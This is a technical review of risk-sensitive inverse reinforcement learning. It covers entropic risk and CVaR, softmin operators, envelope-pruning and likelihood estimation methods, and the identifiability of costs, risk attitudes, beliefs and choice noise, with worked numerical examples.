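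If we divide every cost in the example by ten and keep λ at 0.1, the risky action's assessed cost under entropic risk falls by a factor of nearly 900, to 0.053. CVaR at level 0.5 can at most double the 1% chance, so its assessed cost for the risky action falls only from 0.8 to 0.08. The safe action has the lower assessed cost under both measures, but when the costs are large, a Boltzmann agent with entropic risk would almost never take the risky one. We therefore learn little from a fitted λ unless we also know the units and range of the costs.

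The same dependence on scale causes numerical problems. Ito and Kashima trained a controller to balance a simulated pendulum, and learning failed when λ was above 0.03 or below −0.03. They note that the usable range depends on the size of the costs and that other methods based on exponential utility have the same problem. When they lengthened the pendulum without retraining, the more risk-averse controllers within that range performed better, as we would expect from an agent that plans against an adversary. However, they tested only one task, with one selected controller for each value of λ.

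The amount of data needed also depends on λ times the range of possible costs. With λ = 0.1, an outcome that costs 100 and occurs once in 22,000 trials has an expected cost of 0.0045 but an entropic risk of 6.94. A smaller sample will probably not include the outcome, and the estimate will then be close to zero. This explains the exponential lower bound that Mortensen and Talebi proved for learning a near-optimal policy.

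The earlier upper bound on sample complexity had twice the exponent of the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) closed that gap by showing that both bounds grow as the exponential of |λ|/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A companion paper, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), shows that exponential growth is also unavoidable in the worst case when the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset. These results matter for IRL only when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities.

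### What "soft" means in recent papers

Papers on risk-sensitive decisions use "soft" in at least three senses. One, in the work of Singh and colleagues and of Ito and Kashima, refers to the softmin, and therefore to the entropy of the agent's actions. Another, in the "soft robust" processes of Zhang and colleagues, means that nature incurs a penalty for changing the transition probabilities rather than facing a strict limit, while the agent still takes the best action.

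*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) uses "soft-value function" to mean the entropic risk of the total reward. The agent receives no entropy bonus, and its own random actions count as a source of risk. This definition and the one used here can give values with opposite signs. In state G, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 has a mean cost of 0.269 and a soft value of −0.313 under the definition used here. Under Granados and Pacheco's definition with λ = 1, the same policy has a soft value of 0.380.

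| Source | How the agent chooses | What the risk measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Softmin | Current cost and next state, with a coherent measure |
| Ito and Kashima | Softmin | Total cost plus log π, with entropic risk |
| Enders and colleagues | Entropy bonus | Total reward plus entropy, with entropic risk |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues | Softmin relative to a default policy | Uncertainty about the transition model, with entropic risk |
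| Zhang and colleagues | Best action | Next state, with any convex measure |
| Granados and Pacheco | No entropy bonus | Next state and own actions, with entropic risk |
| Thoppe and colleagues | Best action | Next state, with entropic risk |

Eight years before Ito and Kashima, Grau-Moya and colleagues published a recursion with separate parameters for choice and caution, and proved that it has a single solution. But their agent is cautious only about which model of the environment is correct, and averages over chance events within each model. If the agent knows the odds of a gamble, its caution parameter has no effect. In decision theory, this is an attitude to ambiguity rather than the attitude to risk that λ describes in Ito and Kashima's model.

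The symbols, like the vocabulary, are inconsistent. Several of these papers use β for the risk parameter, but a positive β means risk-seeking in Granados and Pacheco's paper and risk-averse in both papers by Bahrami and colleagues.

### Two versions of the softmin

For their experiments, Singh and colleagues replaced the softmin with the average cost-to-go under the Boltzmann policy,

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a),

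because they found it more numerically stable. This is the value for an agent who expects to choose at random later and gets no benefit from doing so. In our example, it is 0.269 for G and 4 for B, so the probability of the risky action is 0.243 under the expectation and 0.047 under CVaR.

The average has some appeal as a model of mistakes, and copying every action in a state does not change it. But it is not monotone, so a state can look better after one of its actions becomes worse. If the costlier action in G costs 3 instead of 1, the average falls from 0.269 to 0.142 because the agent chooses that action less often. The softmin correctly rises, from −0.313 to −0.049.

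This also breaks the convergence proof. Suppose two actions cost 0 and 3, and β = 1. Raising the first cost and lowering the second by the same small amount raises the average by 1.18 times that amount. Errors can therefore grow from one pass to the next unless the discount factor γ is small enough. With two actions, the multiplier never exceeds about 1.2, so convergence is guaranteed when γ is below about 0.83.

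With weaker discounting, the recursion can have more than one solution. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) constructed a two-state process for which the recursion has two solutions when the discount factor is 0.98 and β = 16.55. A standard learning algorithm kept moving between them without converging.

Asadi and Littman recommend an operator they call mellowmax. In terms of costs, it is the softmin plus (log n)/β, the same correction that removed the effect of copying every action in B. They prove that it never enlarges errors, and their proof also covers the ordinary softmin when the number of actions is fixed. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) objects that mellowmax does not directly provide a policy, because the average cost under a Boltzmann policy with the same β differs from the mellowmax value. Making the two agree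 requires solving numerically for a separate β in each state. This is unnecessary in maximum-entropy IRL, because the entropy bonus accounts for the difference.

The driving model looks only a few stages ahead, so it has a single solution whichever version we use. The lack of monotonicity still matters for fitting it. Singh and colleagues state that the gradient formulas keep the same form when the average replaces the softmin, with β added to the Boltzmann weights. For the softmin, the derivative with respect to the cost of action a is simply π(a | s). For the average, it is

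π(a | s) [1 − β(Q(s, a) − Q̄)],

where Q̄ is the average itself. The formulas in the paper leave out the factor in brackets, which is negative for any action whose cost exceeds the average by more than 1/β. For the action that costs 3, the true derivative is −0.088, while the formula in the paper gives +0.047.

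## How are cost weights and risk attitudes estimated from demonstrations?

To fit a risk-sensitive model, the analyst must find cost weights θ and a risk envelope that together explain the expert's actions. The difficulty depends mostly on how far ahead the expert plans. If the expert makes a single decision and never makes mistakes, each recorded action rules out part of the possible envelope, and the analyst can use linear programming. For an expert who plans several uncertain stages ahead, Singh and colleagues maximise a likelihood instead of using these exact constraints.

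### Cutting down the envelope

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, estimates the envelope when the analyst already knows the expert's costs. The method starts with all probability distributions over the possible disturbances, which are events the expert cannot control, and uses each demonstration to remove some of these distributions.

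A driver following another car chooses a gap u between 0 and 1. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the cost is u², because a large gap is inconvenient. If it brakes, the cost is 1 + (1 − u)², because a small gap is dangerous. The driver thinks the probability of braking is between 0.2 and 0.6. Braking never gives the lower cost, so the worst case is a probability of 0.6, and the gap that minimises expected cost at that probability is also 0.6.

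The analyst observes only the gap. For any probability v of braking, the slope of the expected cost is 2(u − v), so a gap of 0.6 can be optimal only if v = 0.6. The expected cost is then 0.84. No distribution in the envelope can give this gap a higher expected cost, since the driver would then have used that distribution as the worst case. Every v in the envelope therefore satisfies

0.36(1 − v) + 1.16v ≤ 0.84,

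which simplifies to v ≤ 0.6. One demonstration has revealed the driver's upper limit exactly.

The general procedure has three steps:

1. Write down the conditions for the demonstrated action to be optimal (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). Under the expert's worst-case distribution, the expected cost must have zero slope in each control, unless the control is at its limit and could reduce the cost only by going past it.
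2. Among all distributions that meet these conditions, find the one that gives the demonstrated action the highest expected cost, τ′. The costs and slopes are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program.
3. Remove every distribution under which the action's expected cost exceeds τ′. The distributions that remain lie in a half-space.

The expert's worst-case distribution meets the conditions in step 1 (if several distributions tie for worst, a mixture of them does). Therefore τ′ is at least the cost the expert assessed, so the cut never removes part of the true envelope.

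However, the cut can remove too little. Each control that is not at its limit supplies one equation. In the example, one equation determines the one unknown probability. With many disturbances and few controls, many distributions satisfy the equations, and the linear program picks the one with the highest expected cost, which may lie well outside the envelope. Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with five controls and three disturbances. Five equations are normally more than enough to determine two free probabilities, which helps explain why about 20 demonstrations recovered the envelope closely.

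Some demonstrations remove no distributions from the envelope. If braking had no fixed cost, the two costs would be u² and (1 − u)². The driver would choose a gap of 0.5, which costs 0.25 whether or not the car ahead brakes. We could infer from this choice that the envelope includes a probability of 0.5, but the algorithm only removes distributions, so it cannot use that information.

Mistakes are more damaging. If the driver in the original example mistakenly leaves a gap of 0.4, the algorithm removes every probability above 0.4, including part of the true envelope, and later demonstrations cannot restore that part.

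### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the envelope left after pruning predicts the expert's action exactly throughout some region of states. The proof assumes infinitely many optimal demonstrations, from states that come arbitrarily close to every point in that region. It covers the version of the algorithm in which each linear program searches only the distributions that have not yet been pruned.

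The theorem requires the cost to be strictly convex in the action for every disturbance. It also requires the cost to vary continuously with the state and to have bounded level sets, which ensures that a best action exists. Convexity guarantees that an action with zero slope is a minimum, so the demonstrated action is optimal for the surviving envelope as well as for the true one. Strict convexity makes that optimum unique, so both envelopes give the same predicted action. Without convexity, an action with zero slope could be only a local minimum or even a maximum. The surviving set would still contain the true envelope, but its predictions could be wrong.

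The theorem is about actions, and the surviving envelope can stay larger than the true one. In the example, braking is always the worse outcome, so we can't learn the driver's lower limit of 0.2 from the data. This is harmless if the model is used only in similar situations. To find the lower limit, we need a situation where braking is the better outcome. If the fixed cost of 1 applied when the car ahead kept its speed, the driver would leave a gap of 0.2, and the cut would be v ≥ 0.2.

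In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) have a robot create such situations deliberately. The direction of a cut depends only on the costs of the expert's action under each disturbance, so the robot can predict it without solving a linear program. For each possible manoeuvre, the robot calculates how much the next cut would differ in direction from earlier useful ones, averaged over possible responses. It then chooses a manoeuvre at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of this difference.

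In their simulations, this made pruning faster and more reliable. But the method assumes that the envelope stays fixed while the robot changes how often it brakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust their assessments to what they observe. Their test with human drivers does not settle whether the assumption holds, because the leading car's manoeuvres came from a fixed distribution. They only checked afterwards whether their rule would have favoured the informative manoeuvres.

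### Unknown costs

If the cost weights are also unknown, the optimality conditions multiply each disturbance probability v(j) by each feature weight θ(h), so the program is no longer linear. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, z(j, h) = v(j)θ(h), and prune the set of possible z. They can require the weights to sum to one because coherent risk measures are positively homogeneous, so rescaling the costs does not change the best action. Summing z over disturbances gives the weights, and summing over features gives the probabilities.

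The substitution enlarges the set of possible experts. Any table of non-negative numbers that sums to one is a valid z, but it equals a product of probabilities and weights only if the weights are the same for every disturbance. The linear program therefore allows a driver who cares mostly about time when the car ahead brakes and mostly about comfort when it does not. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners of the surviving set give similar weights and whether each is close to a true product. If either check fails, the separate estimates of costs and risk are unreliable.

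### Why the cuts fail over several stages

In the driving study, the car in front chooses a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. Singh and colleagues divide the driver's plan into a "prepare" phase of 0.7 seconds before each new manoeuvre and a "react" phase of 0.8 seconds after it. During the prepare phase, the driver tries to reach a position that will be easy to recover from. The driver's actions in the react phase can depend on which manoeuvre occurs.

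A record of the drive shows only one of the driver's possible reactions. If the car ahead brakes, we see how the driver responds but not what the driver would have done if that car had accelerated. Whether the preparation was optimal depends on all the planned reactions, including the ones that never took place.

When only one uncertain manoeuvre lies ahead, the analyst can fill in the reactions that were not observed. Nothing else in the plan is uncertain once that manoeuvre is known, so the analyst can infer the cost weights from the observed reactions without considering risk. The analyst can then use those weights to compute the best reaction to every other manoeuvre and apply a cut. Chen and colleagues use this approach, with 40 initial stages to recover the weights.

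The estimation problem becomes non-convex and intractable when the driver looks two manoeuvres ahead. A missing reaction then depends on how the driver assesses the next uncertain manoeuvre, and therefore on the unknown envelope, so the optimality conditions multiply unknown reactions by unknown probabilities.

### A finite set of plans and a box of probabilities

Singh and colleagues replace the optimality conditions with the Boltzmann rule, which allows for mistakes. Normalising a Boltzmann distribution over every possible combination of preparation and reaction would take too much computation, so they reduce each participant's recorded controls to a small set of sequences. They do this with K-means clustering, which groups similar recordings and represents each group by its average. The driver chooses among 15 sequences for the next 1.5 seconds and 5 for the 1.5 seconds after that. To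 compute the likelihood, they treat each recorded segment as a choice of the sequence closest to it.

This simplification removes the driver's reactions, because each sequence covers a whole 1.5-second stage and the modelled driver commits to it before learning the next manoeuvre. A real driver who brakes in response to the car ahead therefore looks like one who had decided to brake in advance. The timing of the original plan is kept only in the costs, which depend on the old manoeuvre for the first 0.7 seconds and on the new one after that.

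The envelope also needs a finite description. Singh and colleagues fix the directions of its faces in advance and learn only how far each face moves inwards. For fixed vectors a(j), the envelope is the set of distributions v that satisfy

a(j) · v ≤ b(j) − r(j) for every j,

where b(j) is the largest value of a(j) · v over all distributions. When every offset r(j) is zero, the constraints exclude nothing and the driver guards against the worst manoeuvre. Larger offsets shrink the envelope. Singh and colleagues call this "semi-parametric" because, with enough faces, it can approximate any coherent risk measure.

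Their experiments use eight faces, two for each of the four manoeuvres, to set a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The car ahead does nothing, accelerates or decelerates with probability 0.3 each, and changes lanes with probability 0.1. If both limits equal the true probability for every manoeuvre, the driver is risk-neutral. CVaR at level 0.5 corresponds to upper limits of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. However, the fitted limits need not include the true probabilities, so the same eight numbers can also describe mistaken beliefs.

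To evaluate a sequence a, let Φⱼ(a) be its total features if manoeuvre j occurs, and let Vⱼ(a) be the soft value of the next stage. Then

Q(a) = max Σ vⱼ [θ · Φⱼ(a) + Vⱼ(a)],

where the sum runs over manoeuvres and the maximum over the envelope. Each maximum is a small linear program. With two stages, scoring one recorded segment takes 315 of them, 15 for the next stage and 300 for the one after.

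The probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(−βQ(a)). The driver makes a new plan at the start of every segment, so the log-likelihood of a drive is the average over its segments. Singh and colleagues maximise it over θ and r, again requiring the weights to sum to one. In the risk-neutral model with β fixed at 1, the size of the weights determines how consistently the expert chooses. Here the total size of the weights is fixed and the maximisation does not include β, so the analyst must set β separately. If the chosen value is wrong for a particular driver, the fitted limits may partly compensate for the error.

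### The gradient

If the driver chose a*, the log-likelihood of that segment is

ℓ = −βQ(a*) − log Σ exp(−βQ(a)),

and its gradient is

∇ℓ = β [Σ π(a)∇Q(a) − ∇Q(a*)].

We therefore need to know how each cost-to-go changes with the parameters. Consider a single stage first, where Q(a) = max Σ vⱼ θ · Φⱼ(a). A small change in θ normally leaves the worst-case distribution v* where it is, so

∇Q(a) = Σ vⱼ* Φⱼ(a) with respect to θ.

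This is the average of the sequence's features under its own worst-case distribution. The risk-neutral model uses the true probabilities for every sequence, but in the risk-sensitive model the distribution depends on the sequence. This is because braking may be the worst event for a driver who speeds up, and acceleration the worst for one who slows down.

For the offsets, we use a standard result about linear programs. Every constraint has a dual variable ηⱼ, which gives the change in the maximum when the constraint loosens by one unit. Increasing r(j) tightens the constraint, so

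∇Q(a) = −η(a) with respect to r.

Substituting this into ∇ℓ gives

∇ℓ = β [η(a*) − Σ π(a)η(a)] with respect to r.

A face of the envelope moves inwards if it adds more to the assessed cost of the driver's choice than to that of the model's average choice. The envelope therefore shrinks when people choose options that have a high assessed cost under the current envelope.

For example, a person may choose between a safe cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4. Let the upper limit on the probability of losing be 1 − r, with β = 1. At r = 0.2, the gamble has an assessed cost of 3.2, and the model predicts that the person will gamble 10% of the time. The dual variable is 4 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so each gamble in the data contributes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 to the gradient and each safe choice contributes −0.4. These contributions balance when the person gambles 10% of the time, so fitting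 the limit makes the predicted frequency of gambling match the observed frequency.

With several stages, we apply the chain rule backwards from the last stage. The gradient for a sequence is the sum of the terms above and the average of ∇Vⱼ(a) under the worst-case distribution. For a true softmin, ∇V is the average of ∇Q over the next stage's choices, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. The published softmin omits β, so those probabilities use an inverse temperature of 1. Singh and colleagues update r by gradient steps, and if a step would make the envelope empty, they move r to the nearest valid value. They update θ by multiplying each weight by an exponential of its gradient and rescaling, which keeps the weights positive.

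### Why the likelihood can have several peaks

The log-likelihood of one choice is β[V − Q(a*)], where V is the soft value. In a one-stage risk-neutral model, every Q is linear in θ, so V and therefore the log-likelihood are concave in θ.

With a coherent risk measure, Q is the maximum of linear functions of θ, so it is convex. The term −Q(a*) is still concave, but V is now a softmin of convex functions, which may be neither convex nor concave.

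Suppose plan A always takes half an hour and half a litre of fuel, while plan B takes either an hour and no fuel or a litre and no time, with equal probability. The weights on hours and litres are θ and 1 − θ, so plan A costs 0.5 for any θ. An agent who guards against the worst case assigns plan B a cost equal to the larger of θ and 1 − θ. If this agent chooses A and β = 1, the log-likelihood is −0.474 when only time matters, −0.474 when only fuel matters, and −0.693 when they matter equally. The likelihood has two separate peaks, at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and is lower everywhere between them. For a risk-neutral agent, both plans have an expected cost of 0.5 for any θ, so the log-likelihood is −0.693 throughout.

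The offsets cause the opposite problem. In a single stage, the linear program's value is concave in r, so V is also concave. But −Q(a*) is convex, which can make the likelihood non-concave when the chosen action is risky.

The likelihood of the risk-neutral benchmark in the driving study is not guaranteed to have a single peak either, because the benchmark also plans two stages ahead. Its Q includes the soft value of the second stage, which is concave in θ even with a true softmin, so −Q(a*) includes a convex part. In the ordinary causal model, that part cancels on average against the score of the next recorded decision, but here it does not, because the driver makes a new two-stage plan for the next segment.

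The risk-sensitive likelihood also has kinks where the worst-case distribution jumps from one corner of the envelope to another. Singh and colleagues show that it is differentiable almost everywhere and handle the exceptions with two fixes. If a face no longer touches the envelope, they increase its offset by 0.01. If the costs are exactly perpendicular to a face, so that several distributions tie for worst, they perturb the costs slightly. This likelihood-based method lacks both guarantees of the pruning method, so the fitted envelope may not contain the true one, and the predictions may not converge with more data.

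### The missing covariance term

As noted earlier, the implementation replaces the softmin with the Boltzmann-weighted average Q̄, but the published gradient formulas ignore the effect of costs on the choice probabilities. With that effect included, the gradient in θ or r is

∇Q̄ = Σ π(a)∇Q(a) − β Cov(Q, ∇Q),

where the covariance is taken over the agent's random choice of action. The published formula contains only the first term. The covariance is zero if all actions have the same cost or the same gradient, but not in general.

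Omitting the covariance term can give the gradient in r the wrong sign. Suppose the safe-or-gamble choice is the second stage of a plan, again with β = 1 and r = 0.2. The published formula gives −0.399 for the derivative of Q̄ with respect to r. The covariance term adds 0.790, so the true derivative is +0.391. Increasing r lowers the gamble's assessed cost, but it also makes the agent gamble more often, and the gamble still has a higher assessed cost than the safe action.

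The error affects only the second stage of the driver's plan, since the formula for the immediate choice is correct. But a program that follows the published formula will stop where the wrong gradient is zero, which may not be a maximum of the likelihood. The risk-neutral benchmark uses the same recursion with an expectation in place of the risk measure, so the omission can affect both fits, possibly by different amounts.

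### Methods that start from different knowledge

Other methods do not estimate costs and a risk envelope together. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the costs as known and learn the parameters of a utility function. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learn a policy whose worst outcomes should be no worse than the expert's. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fixes the risk measure and learns a probability distribution for each reward.

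| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, one decision | Costs or cost features; an expert who makes no mistakes | Envelope and, approximately, cost weights |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, plus control over the disturbances | Envelope and, with several steps, cost weights |
| Singh and colleagues, several stages | Cost features, face directions, β | Cost weights and offsets |
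| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Costs, transition probabilities, type of utility function | Utility parameters |
| Lacotte and colleagues | CVaR level, candidate weights on CVaR, access to the environment | Policy and an auxiliary cost function |
| *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Risk measure, prior, type of reward distribution | Reward distributions and policy |

**Learning a utility function.** Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent compares each outcome with its current assessment Q. In terms of costs, let Z be the immediate cost plus the discounted cost-to-go of the best next action. An outcome above Q is an overrun, and one below it is a saving. For the utility function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains and losses, Q is the number that satisfies

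k₋ E[overrun^ζ₋] = k₊ E[saving^ζ₊].

The parameters k₋ and k₊ set the importance of overruns and savings, and the exponents ζ₋ and ζ₊ control how quickly that importance grows with their size. If all four parameters are 1, Q is the expected cost. If overruns count twice as much as savings, the gamble between 0 and 4 has an assessed cost of 2.67 instead of 2. With an exponential utility, Q is the entropic risk.

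The observed choices follow a Boltzmann distribution in Q, but the recursion for Q uses an ordinary minimum, so the agent expects to choose perfectly from then on. To find the gradient, Ratliff and Mazumdar differentiate the equation for Q and solve the resulting equation iteratively. Exponents below 1 make the slope infinite where an outcome equals Q, so they propose a slightly shifted version of the function with a finite slope. The likelihood is not concave, and in their grid-world tests they start from five random sets of parameters and keep the best fit. Singh and colleagues object that the analyst rarely knows the right type of utility function, and that solving the whole decision problem for every gradient takes a lot of computation.

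Prospect-theory utilities do not generally produce convex risk measures, although Ratliff and Mazumdar describe theirs as convex. With both exponents at ½ and k₋ = k₊, the agent assesses a 10% chance of a cost of 1 at 0.012. Combining half of each of two such risks that cannot occur together gives a 20% chance of a cost of 0.5, which the agent assesses at 0.029. Under a convex measure, this value could not exceed 0.012. The model can therefore describe people who dislike diversifying, which no coherent measure can do.

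Lacotte and colleagues want a policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR is no higher than the expert's. They apply CVaR once to the total cost of a run, not at every stage. The true costs are unknown, so they train a second network, the discriminator, to find a cost function that gives the learner a higher mean cost plus κ times CVaR than the expert. They then update the policy to reduce the difference. The analyst sets the CVaR level and tries several values of κ. They use the learned cost function to train the policy and do not present it as an estimate of the expert's preferences.

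Lacotte and colleagues prove that matching an expert's average behaviour does not ensure matching its tail risk. If the learner's average visits to states and actions differ from the expert's by δ, their CVaRs at level α can differ by at least δ/α. Suppose the expert never has an accident, while in 5% of runs the learner has one with a cost of 1. Their mean costs differ by only 0.05, but their CVaRs at level 0.05 differ by 1. Estimating the tail also takes more data, because only the worst runs are informative. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert runs, compared with between 1 and 20 in the original risk-neutral work. With α = 0.3, only 30 of the 100 were in the tail.

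**Learning random rewards.** Wu, Zhao and Wu's *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward for the same action in the same state to vary. Standard IRL compares the expert's average total reward with the learner's, whereas this method compares their full distributions. In terms of costs, the expert's total should be no higher than the learner's at every quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The loss adds up the amounts by which the expert's quantiles exceed the learner's. If the expert always incurs a cost of 2 and the learner incurs 0 or 4 with equal probability, the averages are equal but the loss is 1, because the expert's cost is higher by 2 over the lower half of the quantiles.

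The algorithm alternates between updating the reward distributions to reduce this loss, with a penalty for moving far from a prior, and improving the policy according to a fixed risk measure plus an entropy bonus. The default measure is CVaR at level 0.05. The convergence theorem assumes a nested risk measure, but the algorithm applies the measure to the distribution of the total reward, so the theorem does not quite apply to it.

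The choice of risk measure matters because a cautious expert does not dominate a gambler, even under the correct costs. An expert who prefers a sure cost of 2 to the gamble still has a loss of 1 against a learner who gambles. The loss disappears only if the learner also avoids the gamble, which requires a similar attitude to risk. The paper reports that results are not sensitive to the choice of measure if it is reasonably close to the expert's preferences, and it leaves learning the measure from demonstrations to future work. It also cites a related method by Lazzati and Metelli (2026) that matches the expert's distribution of total reward directly, but the main version assumes a known reward function.

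## Can costs, risk attitude, beliefs and noise be told apart?

Suppose an analyst watches an expert in one environment and allows a separate cost for every state and action. Then, for any risk-sensitive Boltzmann expert, some risk-neutral agent with different costs behaves identically.

To prove this, let V be the risk-sensitive agent's soft value, so that V is the softmin of

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′) | s, a).

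Now take a risk-neutral agent with the same β and the cost

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ (ρ(V(s′) | s, a) − E[V(s′) | s, a]).

If we try V as this agent's soft value, the expectations cancel:

c′(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] = c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′) | s, a) = Q(s, a).

The costs-to-go are the original ones, and their softmin is V, so V solves the risk-neutral recursion. That recursion has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two agents have the same costs-to-go and the same policy. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the same argument applies backwards from the last step, but c′ may change from step to step because V does.

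The new cost adds a penalty for uncertainty. In the earlier two-stage example, the risky action has an assessed cost of 3.307 under CVaR at level 0.5 and 1.497 under the expectation, so the penalty is 1.810. A risk-neutral agent with this penalty added to its cost takes the risky action 9.1% of the time, exactly as the CVaR agent does.

The two agents stop behaving alike when the environment changes. If the risky action always led to the better state, G, the CVaR agent would take it 79% of the time, but the risk-neutral agent would still incur the surcharge and take it only 38% of the time. Researchers often infer preferences to make predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little. In it, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax to predict what would happen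 under a lower one.

The result is a special case of a theorem by Cao and colleagues. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state. There is exactly one cost function for which a risk-neutral maximum-entropy agent has policy π and soft value v:

c(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a] − (1/β) log π(a | s).

Choosing v = V gives c′. The theorem applies regardless of how the policy arose, so unrestricted costs can also fit behaviour that comes from mistaken beliefs or habits. With n states and k actions, the policy has n(k − 1) independent numbers and the cost function has nk, which leaves n undetermined even before we add parameters for risk.

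Replacing E with ρ in the formula gives a cost function that makes a CVaR agent behave like a risk-neutral one. If the costs are unrestricted, both models therefore fit data from a single environment equally well.

Wrong beliefs can also explain behaviour that comes from a coherent risk measure. If a risk-neutral agent has the true costs but mistakes the worst-case distribution in the envelope for the real one, it has the same recursion and policy as an agent that uses the risk measure. In the two-stage example, the risk-neutral agent believes that the risky action always leads to the worse state, B.

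### Restricting the costs

The usual restriction is the weighted sum of features, θ · f(s, a). By the theorem, a risk-neutral model of this form can reproduce the expert's policy only if there are weights θ and a function h for which

θ · f(s, a) = c′(s, a) + γ E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

in every state and for every action. Whether such weights exist depends on how many features there are and how varied the expert's decisions are.

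For the van driver from the earlier example, the risk-neutral model fits the observed choices exactly, with weights of 0.405 for an hour and 1.504 for a water crossing. A model that uses CVaR at level 0.8 also fits them exactly, with weights of 1.216 and 3.125. Each model has two weights to fit two free choice probabilities, so with these features the choices can't rule out either model.

Observing the driver on dry days would distinguish the two models. When there is no chance of a flood, the risk-neutral model predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 69% of the time, and the CVaR model predicts 92%. The predictions differ because the models fit the same risky choices with different weights, and the riskless choice depends only on the weights.

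To separate the models in a single environment, the analyst needs more independent choice probabilities than free parameters. Even that may not be enough if the surcharge resembles one of the features. The models are also hard to separate when a large neural network represents the costs, because the network may be able to learn the surcharge.

### Noise and risk

Even when we know the costs, we can confuse an agent's risk aversion with how consistently it chooses the option it considers better. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent with β = 1 gambles with probability 0.269, and so does an agent with β = 1/3 who uses CVaR at level 0.5. The second agent considers the gamble worse by 3 instead of 1, but is a third as sensitive to that difference.

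The log-odds of gambling are −β(ρ(gamble) − 1), so one frequency determines only the product of β and the assessed difference. Other choices separate the two:

| Alternative to a sure cost of 1 | Risk-neutral, β = 1 | CVaR at level 0.5, β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 at even odds | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 at even odds | 0.269 | 0.378 |
| 2 for certain | 0.269 | 0.417 |

The choice between two sure costs is the most informative because it does not involve the risk measure. An analyst would need about 140 choices involving the second gamble, but only about 75 between sure costs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

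This method assumes that β is the same for every choice. If people choose less consistently when they face a gamble than when they compare sure costs, we cannot use the β estimated from riskless choices to interpret the risky ones.

### Mistaken beliefs and ambiguity

An envelope whose only distribution is wrong describes a risk-neutral person with mistaken beliefs. To distinguish mistaken beliefs from caution, we need to vary both which outcome is bad and what the person knows.

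Suppose the gamble depends on the colour of a ball. Red costs 4, black costs 0, and the two colours are equally likely, but we do not tell people the odds. Three people have β = 1. The first believes red has a probability of 0.625. The second is unsure of the odds and guards against any probability of red between 0.375 and 0.625. The third assumes even odds and applies CVaR at level 0.8. All three assess the gamble as a cost of 2.5, so they choose it with the same probability when the alternative is a sure cost of 1.

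| Person | Red costs 4 | Black costs 4 instead | Red costs 4, even odds announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.269 |
| Aversion to ambiguity | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.269 |
| Aversion to known risk | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Swapping the costs identifies the mistaken belief, because a person who expects red will welcome a gamble that is bad only on black. Announcing the odds identifies the aversion to known risk, provided the person trusts the announcement. Letting the person watch many draws should have a similar effect, but it would both correct the mistaken belief and reduce the ambiguity, so it cannot distinguish the two.

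The swap works for any gamble. For example, if Z is a cost between 0 and 4, a person who uses a single distribution gives Z and 4 − Z assessed costs that add up to 4, but the total can exceed 4 for a person whose risk envelope contains more than one distribution.

Ordinary behaviour seldom includes both versions of a gamble. As long as braking is the worst thing the car ahead can do, a driver who overestimates how often it brakes will keep the same distance as one who is unsure how often it brakes and guards against it.

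### What several environments reveal

If the same risk-neutral expert acts in two environments, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives two expressions for the same cost. Setting them equal gives, for every state and action,

v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] − (1/β) log π₁(a | s) = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] − (1/β) log π₂(a | s).

The policies, discount factors and transition probabilities are known, so these are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues call the environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations without the two policy terms hold only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. In that case, at most one cost function explains both policies, up to an added constant.

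In terms of the deposit schemes described earlier, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if the analyst can add one scheme in the first environment and a different one in the second and end up with identical costs. Cao and colleagues also warn that when identification is close to failing, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the costs.

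The environments can differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to two experts in the same environment who discount the future differently.

The theorem also provides a test. If no cost function explains both policies, the expert is not a risk-neutral maximum-entropy agent with the assumed β, discount factors and beliefs, although the test does not identify which assumption is wrong. Passing the test does not prove that the expert is risk-neutral.

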